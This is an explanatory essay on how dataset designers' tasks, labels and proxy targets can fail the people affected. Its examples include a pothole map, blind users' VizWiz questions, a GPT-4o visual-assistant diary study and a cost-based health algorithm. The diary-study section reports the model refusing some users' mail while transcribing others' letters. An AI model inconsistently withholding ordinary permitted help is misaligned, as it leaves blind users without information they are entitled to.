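# How Dataset Designers' Task Assumptions Diverge from the Needs of Affected Users

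## What dataset designers decide, and who is affected

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, recordings, texts or records about people, used to train a model to perform a task or to test how well it performs. In supervised learning, the examples have labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. The dataset's designer, who may be a researcher, a company or a public body, decides what the task is, where the examples come from, what the labels record and whose answer counts as correct. The people who later use the model, or about whom it helps to make decisions, may have had no part in these choices. A model can reproduce its labels almost without error and still not give these people the answer they need.

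In a hypothetical city, the roads department wants to know which potholes to fill first, so repair engineers accurately grade the potholes in thousands of street photographs as low, medium or high severity. A contractor trains a model on the photographs, and it matches the engineers' grades on nearly every new picture. The city publishes the results as a public map of street conditions. A wheelchair user then checks the map to find out whether the pavement (sidewalk) between the station and a clinic is passable. The map shows potholes in the road, but not the missing kerb ramp at the second crossing or the pole in the middle of a narrow stretch of pavement.

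### From a task to a working system

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, describes a task as a space of possible inputs, a space of possible outputs and an expected mapping between them. In the invented city, the input is a street photograph, the output is a grade for each pothole, and the mapping is how an engineer gets from the photograph to the grades.

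Where the examples come from limits what a model can learn. *A Computer Vision-assisted Approach to Automated Real-Time Road Infrastructure Management* (2022) describes a road-damage dataset of 21,041 photographs taken by a smartphone on a vehicle's dashboard, with damage classes from Japanese road-maintenance guidebooks. *RDD2022* (Arya, Maeda and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger dataset of 47,420 road images from six countries, covering potholes and three kinds of crack. Its creators expect municipalities and road agencies to use it for low-cost monitoring, and a camera facing the carriageway is a sensible choice for that purpose.

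Annotators then assign the labels. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience on annotation teams. They report that some teams have experts write "gold" labels for part of the data, and others collect several answers per example and keep the majority answer. The labels a team treats as correct are its ground truth, however they were produced.

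Developers usually divide the labelled examples into three portions, which Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, likens to a student's study guide, practice tests and final exam. The model learns from the training data, developers compare versions of it on the validation data, and they hold back the test data until the end. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the aim of training as finding a function f that minimises

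$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[\,J(f(x),y)\,]$$

Here x is an example, y is its label, P̂ is the distribution of the training examples, and J penalizes the distance between the model's output f(x) and the label. A need has no influence on what the model learns if it isn't reflected in the examples, the labels or the penalty.

The designer also picks a scoring rule for the final test. A common one is accuracy, the share of test examples on which the output matches the label, but a city most worried about deep potholes might instead count the high-severity ones the system misses. Once published, a dataset and its scoring rule can become a benchmark that research groups use to compare their systems. In *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators and argue that benchmarks shape which problems a research community considers worth solving and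 what it counts as good performance. Their interviewees made these choices under deadlines and tight budgets. One wanted a balance of men and women in a video collection but kept it unbalanced rather than discard material.

Later developers inherit such compromises. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who probe language models for harmful behaviour, found that reusing a dataset often meant adopting its definitions and categories of harm. Finally, at deployment, somebody sets thresholds and builds a screen or map to display the model's output, and other people act on what they see.

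### The rule and the examples

A task exists both as a rule in words and as a set of examples. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, a paper on language technology, Schlangen (2020) calls the rule the task's intensional description and the set of input–output pairs its extensional specification. Paullada and colleagues apply the distinction to machine learning in general. In speech recognition, the rule is to transcribe the audio, and the examples are particular recordings with their transcripts.

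Someone has to turn the rule into an instruction that annotators can follow, and the instruction may be narrower than the rule. Suppose the roads department described its project as "grading the condition of our streets" but told the engineers to grade potholes in the carriageway by depth. The public map would be labelled as showing the condition of the streets, although the model behind it was trained only to grade potholes in the carriageway.

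Schlangen proposes verifying that each pair in a dataset is correct under the rule, and validating that the pairs together exemplify the rule well. A dataset of accurate image descriptions would pass verification even if every picture showed a giraffe, though it would represent image description poorly. The city could pass both checks by renaming its task "pothole grading", but that wouldn't help the wheelchair user, because neither check compares the rule with what anyone needs.

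Paullada and colleagues hold that a task with a direct practical use suits a benchmark if it is well aligned with that use and the dataset is sufficiently representative of what systems will encounter in production. Both conditions affect ecological validity, which is how far test results carry over to the situations in which people would use the system. A designer can build a representative dataset for a task that is poorly aligned with its intended use. Other tasks have no direct use and test an ability, such as reading comprehension. For those, users' needs become an issue once somebody builds a product on the results.

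### Whose use it is

A task that suits one person's purpose may be useless for another's, so it helps to distinguish the people involved. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) identify six roles around a machine learning system: people who create it, operate it, use it to make decisions, are affected by those decisions, supplied personal data for it, or audit it. They devised the list to work out who needs what kind of explanation, but much of it also applies to who needs what from a dataset, if the paying client is added.

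| Party | In the invented city | In a loan application, after Tomsett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct user | The wheelchair user who opens the map | None: the applicant does not operate the system |
| Professional operator | The planner who schedules repairs from the model's grades | The lender's customer-facing staff |
| Person decided about | Residents whose street moves up or down the repair list | The applicant |
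| Data contributor | People who appear in the photographs | Earlier applicants |
| Paying client | The roads department | The lender, if it buys the system from a developer |

Affected users are the direct users and the people decided about. One person can hold several of these positions. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the same person operates a route-planning app, chooses the route and lives with the result. In the loan example, those roles belong to people whose interests conflict. The applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, and the lender fears that applicants who know will game it. For a system that advises doctors on treatment, Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision. The wheelchair user in the invented city might appear in one of the photographs, consult the map, and live on a street that the model ranks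 for repair.

Contributing data does not give people a say in the task it is used for. Several people interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) had produced training data simply by writing and publishing online. Contributors and affected users may also be different people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), in its account of a web-scraped dataset, notes that the person a model makes a decision about may or may not appear in the data used to train it.

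The paying client has far more influence. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In one project, the Sofia team outlined damage on photographs of cars and graded its severity for a Spanish client. The company's founder believed the labels would feed an app for reporting damage to insurers. The man who briefed the annotators did not know what the labels were for and had not asked, since the client's instructions normally contained everything the team needed. Staff took doubts about a label to their superiors and, if necessary, to the client. When the researchers asked what quality meant, people at both companies gave versions of the same answer, that it meant doing what the client expects. Careful work under this arrangement produces labels that are accurate for the client's purpose, but a driver whose claim the app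 assessed would have no part in deciding what the labels should capture.

### What counts as a mismatch

A mismatch is a gap between what the task or label rewards and what particular affected users need. For example, the planner who schedules repairs faces no mismatch, because the engineers' grades are what the planner wanted.

A model's accuracy does not show whether the map helps the wheelchair user, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that, of 100 stretches of street, 20 have a high-severity pothole, 30 have a pavement she cannot pass, and 6 have both. A model that reproduces the engineers' grades perfectly scores 100 per cent. But if she treats "high severity" as a warning, she gets no warning about 24 of the 30 impassable pavements and avoids 14 stretches she could have used.

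Cleaner labels would not change those numbers. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for assessing label quality, defines label noise as a difference between the labels in the dataset and the true ones, and the engineers' labels are already true. Harvey and colleagues count error as only one of five sources of annotation problems, alongside ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They also warn that annotators can agree while misinterpreting the concept in the same way.

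Pothole research has both kinds of problem. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (Aburaddaha, El Shair and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that sorts potholes into three severity classes named after depth bands (under 2 cm, 2 to 5 cm, and over 5 cm). It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Three human annotators reached 0.605 with one another, while the model reached 0.139 with the human panel and 0.098 with physically measured depth. The paper concludes that its classes are perceived visual categories, not depth measurements. Better depth data might fix that problem and help road engineers, but it would do little for people on the sidewalk, because the system first enlarges the road surface and shrinks what the paper calls "irrelevant regions such as sky, sidewalks, and roadside objects". The risk score then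 gives priority to potholes in the path of a car's wheels.

More photographs of the same kind would not help either. Unrepresentative data are a problem in this field, and more data can help with that. *Road Damage Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that one dangerous class of damage is scarce in its Japanese images because road managers repair it as soon as it occurs. Extra examples of that class could help a model detect it. But more data does not help when the labels measure the wrong thing. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of an engineer whose smile detector works badly for women and improves when she adds images of women. Her co-worker, whose model rates female job candidates too low, does the same and nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings of candidates rather than their actual qualifications. In the invented city, doubling the collection to 200 similar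 stretches would double every figure, giving 12 blocked pavements found, 48 missed and 28 false warnings.

Data can also change after deployment. The model might make errors on a new surfacing material, and new photographs with new grades would fix them. The map, however, failed the wheelchair user from its first day. The test score reveals low accuracy but not a mismatch, because it compares the model's output with labels that omit the information she needs.

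The idea overlaps with two categories in Suresh and Guttag's framework. Measurement bias occurs when the chosen features or labels are poor stand-ins for the quantity wanted, and deployment bias occurs when people use or interpret a system inappropriately. Publishing the map looks like deployment bias if the roads department only ever wanted a repair list, and like measurement bias if it meant to serve pedestrians from the start. The distinction matters for deciding who should have acted differently, but the wheelchair user lacks the same information either way.

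People who use mobility aids need to know whether they can get past an obstacle. In *Accessibility for Whom?*, Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) showed 52 photographs of sidewalk barriers to people who use canes, walkers, mobility scooters or wheelchairs, and asked whether they felt confident passing each one with their own aid. Surface problems such as potholes and cracks made up 40 per cent of the barriers that respondents named in their own words, but these were problems with sidewalks, not roads. "Roads are kept smooth. Sidewalks are not," one manual wheelchair user wrote. Confidence when looking at a photograph is weaker evidence than an attempt to get past the obstacle, but it is much closer to what these users need to know than a pothole's depth category.

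### Where a mismatch can enter

Dataset designers do not always agree on what a task is. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) asked 46 practitioners about eight standard language tasks, and no task received the top mark from everyone for being clearly and consistently defined. The paper separates disagreement about the task itself from disagreement about how a benchmark measures performance on it. For affected users, measurement needs to be divided further into what the designer records and whose judgement determines the recorded value. A mismatch with users' needs can therefore come from the task, the quantity recorded or the judgement taken as correct.

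The invented city chose the wrong task. It assessed how badly the carriageway was damaged, and even a precise assessment of that damage can't show whether a wheelchair can get through.

Suppose the city changes the task to predicting passability. Passability is a construct, something the designer wants to know but cannot look up in existing records. The city therefore trains its model on a target variable it already has data for, the number of complaints about each pavement. As a result, streets where nobody complains will look passable.

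Finally, suppose the city stops using the complaints and has its engineers mark each pavement as passable or impassable. The task and the target are now right, but the engineers don't use mobility aids. In the survey by Li and colleagues, cane users judged 28 per cent of the barriers impassable and mobility scooter users 46 per cent, from the same photographs, so the city's ground truth would depend on whom it asked.

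## Questions researchers set and questions users ask

A designer who wants to help a particular group can still choose the wrong task if people outside that group make up the questions. The best-documented case is visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture in words. The researchers who popularised the task in 2015 gave helping visually impaired people as one of its uses, but no public dataset contained blind people's own questions until 2018.

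### Ecological validity

Ecological validity, a term from psychology, is the extent to which test results carry over to real use. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) apply the idea to systems that people operate by typing or speaking ordinary language. They ask whether a higher benchmark score means a more useful system. The answer depends on the use as well as the test. They think the video game Minecraft could be an excellent place to develop such an interface because many people already play it. However, a good score there might mean little for a housework robot.

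"Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces" (de Vries et al., 2020) describes an ideal research procedure that begins with people who need help with a task and ends with those people trying the system. It also describes five common ways in which benchmarks depart from this procedure.

Some designers generate a dataset's language from rules. The grammar behind BabyAI, a set of simulated navigation tasks, has a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Larger grammars tend to produce sentences that nobody would say. One generated sentence combines questions about whom a man's sibling married and whether that sibling influenced three members of a film's crew and another director. In a synthetic restaurant-booking dataset, the customer changes the party size, the city, the cuisine and the price range one after another, nearly always in the same words.

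In some datasets, people supply the language but the task is artificial. GuessWhat players ask yes-or-no questions to find a hidden object in a picture, which no one needs an interface to do. In Room2Room, a robot has to follow directions through a building, such as turning right at the end of a hallway. This seems more practical, but De Vries and colleagues expect that the owner of a household robot would ask it to fetch something and leave the route to the robot.

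The questions in some datasets were written by people who were not prospective users. For Spider, a benchmark for querying databases in plain English, 11 computer science students wrote questions to cover a range of patterns in SQL, the standard database language. Some of the questions read like literal translations of the query. The students did not need the answers, and neither did the crowd workers who wrote the questions in SQuAD, a well-known reading-comprehension dataset.

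In MultiWOZ, a collection of booking conversations, each worker playing a customer followed a script with a set of preferences and a fallback. A search therefore never took more than two attempts, and nobody reconsidered a restaurant after looking at the train times. The scripts also primed the workers' wording. One worker, told to find Chinese food in the south, asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese".

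Datasets drawn from search-engine logs contain real questions from people who wanted answers, but treat each question on its own. De Vries and colleagues cite an earlier study of people querying a database, in which 36 per cent of questions depended on what had come before. *Is This It?* (Bohus, Andrist and colleagues, 2024) reports the same dependence among nine people wearing a headset that talked them through jobs such as changing a computer's hard drive. One participant held up a part and asked "Is this it?", which a system can answer only if it remembers its last instruction and sees the object. The word "it" appeared in 21 per cent of what participants said, compared with 3 per cent in OpenEQA, a benchmark whose question writers watched videos of homes and imagined that they were using an assistant. The activities also differed, so the imagined setting explains only part of the gap.

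A benchmark often departs from the ideal in several ways at once. De Vries and colleagues give examples of these departures but don't measure how much each one matters. Other researchers have measured some of the effects for visual question answering.

### Questions for a robot

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) wanted a task that required many abilities at once but could still be scored automatically. They used 204,721 photographs from COCO, a collection of scenes with several objects in context, and added 50,000 clip-art scenes. Crowd workers wrote three questions about each image.

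The team worried that simple questions, such as what colour a cat is, would test only low-level vision. In pilot studies they asked for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and the robot prompt produced the most interesting and varied questions. The final instructions described a robot that could already name every object, recognise the scene and identify colours and textures. The team asked workers to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer by looking at the picture.

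The workers' questions include what a moustache is made of and whether a person has 20/20 vision. These are reasonable tests of visual reasoning, but someone who cannot see a picture may first want to know what is in it. The instructions steered workers away from that question because the robot supposedly knew the answer. They also discouraged questions that the picture could not answer, though someone who can't see it will sometimes ask them. *Context-VQA* (2023) offers initial evidence that people's questions vary with the context, especially when they can't see the image.

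Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase, and these answers became the labels. If n of the ten gave the same answer as the system, the system scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

so agreement with three people earns full marks. The rule suits short answers, and 89 per cent of the answers were a single word.

### Questions from blind people

From May 2011, blind people used a phone application called VizWiz to photograph something, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from crowd workers, social media contacts or other sources. Over four years, 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions and agreed to let researchers share 48,169 of them anonymously. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned this material into a dataset of 31,173 questions with photographs.

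The most common question was "What is this?" Many questions were conversational, with a "please" or a "thank you", and some recordings had lost their beginning, as in "oven set to thanks?" According to de Vries and colleagues, about a fifth of the questions required the system to read text. For 28.63 per cent of the questions, at least half of the crowd workers who later answered judged the question unanswerable. The photographers had no way to check for blur, bad lighting or a finger over the lens.

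Three leading models trained on VQA 2.0, the successor to the 2015 dataset, reached an accuracy of about 14 per cent on the VizWiz questions. Each could choose only from the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data, which included 824 of the 3,000 most frequent VizWiz answers. Further training on VizWiz raised the best model's accuracy to 47.5 per cent, while people scored 75 per cent by the same measure.

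| | VQA, by Agrawal and colleagues | VizWiz, by Gurari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pictures | COCO photographs and clip art | Blind people's phones |
| Who asks | A sighted worker looking at the picture | The photographer, who cannot see it |
| Why they ask | To defeat an imaginary robot | To find something out |
| Form of the question | Typed | Spoken, then transcribed |
| Labels | Ten brief phrases from sighted workers | Ten brief phrases from sighted workers, who may also reject the picture or the question |

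### Sighted people's answers

VizWiz changed who asked the questions much more than who answered them, as the last row of the table shows. Gurari and colleagues adapted the 2015 method to collect new answers from crowd workers in the United States. They told the workers that blind people had taken the pictures, and they added the replies "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable", but they kept the instruction to give a brief phrase. The average answer was 1.66 words long.

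One or two words are enough to give the colour of a shirt, but not to answer "How do I make this boxed cake?" For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) hired 20 people with experience of describing images for blind people to write long answers to 600 of the VizWiz questions. Their answers averaged 41 words, against 1.7 for the original labels. In a preliminary survey, eight blind and low-vision people generally preferred the long answers, but ranked short ones higher for questions about a single attribute such as colour. Neither length suits every question, and a designer who fixes one in the instructions chooses for the users.

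The describers also disagreed with the crowd about which questions could be answered. They answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had labelled unanswerable, and failed to answer 61 of the 370 that it had labelled answerable, often because they did not recognise the object. The describers often combined a tentative guess with a warning, for instance that a jar's colour suggested pasta sauce but the writing was not fully legible. A user can act on such an answer, perhaps by opening the jar and smelling it, but when a question is labelled "unanswerable", a model gets credit for not attempting one.

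Going by Gurari and colleagues' breakdown by answer type, more than half of the best model's 47.5 per cent accuracy came from correctly replying that a question was unanswerable. The model was right 29 per cent of the time on questions whose answer was something other than "unanswerable", a number, or yes or no.

The scoring rule also penalises useful detail. In *What's Different between Visual Question Answering for Machine "Understanding" Versus for Accessibility?*, Cao, Seelman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that correctly called a flower an iris but got a low score because most annotators had written "flowers". They compared this 2021 model with one from 2017 on questions such as "What is this?" The older model scored higher in 12.6 per cent of cases, but in most of these the newer model had given a correct and more specific answer. The newer model's answer was actually worse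 in only 2.6 per cent of cases. Huh and colleagues found a similar distortion in measures based on overlap with a short reference answer. Google's Gemini, with its brief replies, outscored human describers on these measures, but both blind and sighted evaluators ranked the describers higher.

VizWiz also differs from what blind people ask because its creators had to remove 14,796 of the 48,169 questions, about 31 per cent. They removed 7,477 because the transcript contained fewer than two words, too few for a usable question, and another 7,319 for reasons of privacy or content. Of these, crowd workers flagged 4,626 and two in-house experts flagged 2,693. The experts' categories included faces, financial statements, prescriptions, addressed mail and nudity, along with blurred or cluttered pictures that might conceal something private. The published set is 2,200 questions smaller than these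 removals would leave, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Filtering out pictures with private details was justified. Blind people often show a stranger their credit card or post to get help, but that is no reason to publish the picture. Even a local restaurant's menu could help to identify someone when combined with a library's list of blind members. However, the filter also removed many pictures of prescriptions and letters, which people need help with as much as soup tins. A later version of the dataset, described in *Visual Question Answering* (2021), blanks out private regions such as card numbers and patients' details, so it can keep more pictures. But a model can't learn to read a number that has been blanked out, and Gurari and colleagues suggest creating artificial examples to fill the gap.

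### Two weeks of everyday use

Blind people can now ask a conversational model such questions and follow up on its answers. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an application called VisionPal and asked them to use it in daily life for two weeks in late 2024. VisionPal sent each photograph to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, returned a one-sentence description and then let the user ask questions. Participants used it 551 times, and 375 of those uses led to a conversation.

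Of the initial descriptions, 91.8 per cent contained no invented detail, but the answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable. The researchers sorted the responses to the 549 questions they judged answerable from the photographs.

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Wholly or partly false | 122 | 22.2% |
| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
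| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

Participants most often asked the application to read text or graphics. Of these 156 answers, 34.6 per cent contained false information, and many of the mistakes were hard to notice, such as a dosage of 100 mg in place of 200 mg. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The application said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Participants nevertheless rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Huh and colleagues had found something similar. Blind people in their study rated long answers as highly plausible whatever the source, including answers from a model that sighted people, who could see the pictures, marked down for errors. User satisfaction is therefore a weak check on accuracy in this setting.

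The model's abstentions often involved material it treated as sensitive, but it was inconsistent. It refused to read one participant's mail but transcribed another's letter in full, including details of salary payments. Sensitive content appeared in 16.5 per cent of the diary entries. Gurari and colleagues had removed about 15 per cent of their candidate questions for privacy or content reasons. The two teams used different criteria, but both figures suggest that private material is a substantial part of what blind people want to see.

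The error rate is for GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so it should not be taken as current. What people asked for is likely to date more slowly. The participants were also experienced users of similar applications, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers. The one-sentence descriptions were kept brief to encourage follow-up questions.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues derive a "visual assistant" skill of nine behaviours from the diaries, the interviews and earlier research. An assistant should keep to neutral facts, agree with the user on how much detail to give, and find out what the user is trying to do. It should help the user take a better picture, offer its best interpretation with caveats, and adapt to the user's abilities and surroundings. It should also warn about private information in view, say how certain it is, and refer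 the user elsewhere when it lacks the expertise. Most of these behaviours would earn no credit under the 2015 scoring rule. A system that was shown an image of a kitchen and asked what the user wanted to do there would score zero, because none of the ten annotators would have answered with a question.

Participants differed in how willing they were to keep asking questions. One, who makes clay sculptures, asked many questions to learn how his work would look to sighted people. Another found that getting information out of the application was "like pulling teeth" and preferred tools that needed less prompting.

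The full set is still a proposal, because the study did not build or test a system with all nine. A smaller experiment supports one part of it, anticipating what the user wants to know. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a VizWiz photograph and questions that earlier users had asked about similar pictures. The model was not given the actual question, but its description answered it in 70 of 92 cases, compared with 58 when it had only the photograph. Researchers, not blind users, judged the descriptions. VizWiz was probably in the model's training data, though this applies to both conditions.

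### What artificial tasks are good for

Agrawal and colleagues had good reasons for their design. An artificial task can isolate an ability. The clip-art scenes, for example, let researchers study reasoning without first having to solve object recognition. Artificial tasks also make it cheap to collect questions in bulk. Crowd workers produced more than 760,000, ten times as many as VizWiz users asked in four years. Every research group can test its system on the same questions and have a program score the answers, and no user's private information, such as a prescription, ends up in a public dataset. Bohus and colleagues criticise benchmarks with questions written after the fact, but agree that such benchmarks are useful for probing models systematically.

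The most important argument is that abilities transfer, and that blind users will therefore benefit along with everyone else from work on the general problem. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an early survey, names help for blind people as the most immediate application and argues that a system able to answer arbitrary questions about images as well as humans do would have solved much of computer vision. A more recent survey, *Visual question answering* (2025), reports that developers commonly adapt general models to assist visually impaired people, but that medical images often require specialised models.

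Cao and colleagues tested the argument by running seven models from 2017 to 2021 on both kinds of dataset. Models that did better on VQA 2.0 also did better on VizWiz, so progress carried over. Cao and colleagues then cut the VQA training set to the size of VizWiz to make the comparison fair. Accuracy rose from about 44 to 62 per cent on VQA over the period, but from about 44 to 49 on VizWiz. They take this as a sign that researchers had fitted their designs to the benchmark. Some of the shortfall must come from the VizWiz labels, however, because the newest model lost marks for correct answers.

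Gurari and colleagues found almost no difference between models that had first trained on VQA 2.0 and models that had trained on VizWiz alone, so training on sighted workers' questions added little that was useful to blind people. The design of the models did carry over, but only in part. Attention, a technique that lets a model concentrate on certain regions of a picture, helped less on VizWiz than it typically did elsewhere. Gurari and colleagues suspect this is because many of the photographs contain few objects, so there is less to pick out.

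Much broader training seems to transfer better. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, a captioning model from before the era of large language models averaged 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy. In the later study, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, averaged 2.91. The two studies appear to have defined the top score differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

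The defence therefore holds best for broad abilities, such as recognising objects, and for new ideas whose effects are large. De Vries and colleagues accept artificial tasks for work on conceptual advances but not for incremental research, because nobody knows whether a small gain will carry over to an application. The defence is weakest for abilities the task never requires. Because workers wrote questions that any human could answer from the picture, models did not need to recognise when a picture was too blurred to read, or to ask for a better one.

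As a first step, de Vries and colleagues recommend keeping the cheap artificial data for training and collecting a smaller, realistic set for testing. This would preserve most of the advantages of artificial tasks. But the test needs realistic answers as well as realistic questions. Otherwise, it will still mark the answer "iris" wrong because the annotators wrote "flowers".

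## Measurable outcomes that stand in for need

Researchers could fix part of the problem with visual question answering by collecting blind people's own questions. For other tasks, no record of the right answer exists. A health system may want to know which patients most need extra care, but no field in its database records how much care a person needs. The designer instead picks something the database does contain, such as bills, diagnoses or test results, and trains a model to predict it.

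Need for care is the construct in this example, and next year's bills could be the target variable. Because the bills stand in for need, they are also a proxy label. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe an employer that wants personable sales staff but has no measure of how personable someone is. It therefore defines a good employee as one with high sales, and predicts sales. As with the pothole map, a good test score for the model would not show whether the employer had chosen the right thing to predict.

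### How a team arrives at a target

Passi and Barocas studied a corporate data science team for six months, and one of them worked on the team. One project was for a company they call CarCorp, which collects details from people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells those details to dealers as leads. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

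The business staff agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, so they equated quality with the chance that a dealer could finance the person. Because dealers had different approval rules, the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges that varied by supplier. The analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the task became sorting people by whether they scored above 500. The models did little better than chance at separating people close to that line, and the company halted the project.

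Each step was a reasonable response to missing data, but the changes affected the people who wanted loans. Under the matching plan, most of them would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, though the model would also have learned any biases in the dealers' past decisions. Under the credit-score plan, someone with a score of 480 might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer, and they report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of the choice.

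This kind of improvisation seems to be common. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose target variables. Bricolage means making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees weighed five criteria: validity (whether the target measures the intended construct), predictive performance, simplicity, portability to other institutions, and the resources required. When a target fell short, they revised it using one of five strategies.

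| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Adopts a target from earlier projects | Predicting whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions models did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one target | Defining "academic work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades that test scores would predict |
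| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Moving from heart complications of diabetes to kidney function, which looked easier to predict |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a scarce, trusted one | Estimating reading ability from an early lesson in learning software, then checking the estimates against test scores from a few schools |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of an outcome | Revising the rules for which animals count as having a disease, 20 to 30 times, with a vet |

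The interviewees applied some of the five criteria more strictly than others. They often accepted a less valid target if it was simpler or cheaper, especially when the stakes seemed low. But several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project.

AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people who had the recorded outcome above people who did not. The curve plots the share of the first group that the model flags against the share of the second group that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person from the first group a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the second. At 0.7, the model ranks seven out of ten such pairs correctly.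 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AU-ROC measures how well a model predicts the recorded outcome, so a high score is no evidence that the outcome represents the construct. A team that is strict about AU-ROC and flexible about validity will tend to choose targets that are easy to predict. In the kidney example, the model's inputs were closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so a better score could reflect that overlap more than an ability to predict a patient's future health. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues call the gradual loosening of a criterion "standard erosion" and suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start.

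One interviewee dropped a project even though the model accurately predicted the results of coeliac disease tests. The interviewee had planned to use it on everyone who came to a general clinic, but then realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to their doctors, and found no way to solve this problem.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues do not want teams to choose the target before working with the data, because that work also leads to good ideas nobody would have planned, such as the reading measure. The researchers drew interviewees from their own professional networks and relied on what those people said about their own work, so the study can't show how often teams lower their standards.

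### Why accurate cost predictions can misrank need

A small calculation shows what can go wrong when cost stands in for need. Suppose that a patient's recorded cost depends on need and on access to care:

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{access} \times \text{need}$$

Here k converts care into money, and access is the share of the needed care that the patient actually gets. Let access be 1.0 in group A and 0.7 in group B, and let k be $1,000. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone whose cost reaches $7,000, a patient in group A qualifies with a need of 7 and a patient in group B with a need of 10. For any threshold T,

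$$\text{need required} = \frac{T}{k \times \text{access}}$$

so patients in group B must always have 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much need as patients in group A.

A more accurate model cannot fix this. Suppose a patient in group B has a need of 9 and costs $6,300, while a patient in group A has a need of 7.5 and costs $7,500. A model that predicted both costs exactly would have no error on the test data, but it would still rank the less needy patient first. More records from group B would not help, because they would understate need by the same 30 per cent. Hiding group membership from the model would not help either, because past bills already reflect each patient's access to care, and the model can use them to predict future bills.

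*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends using the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from other researchers, to find problems of this kind. A designer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. In the example, the full 1.43 would remain.

### An algorithm for choosing patients

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used American algorithm with this flaw. Health systems and insurers used this commercial product to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers seldom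 see how a commercial system works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, target variable and scores, as well as the patients' later health records.

The data came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

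The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. If the number of chronic conditions measured need exactly, the formula above would produce the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 if Black patients' access were about 0.79 times that of White patients.

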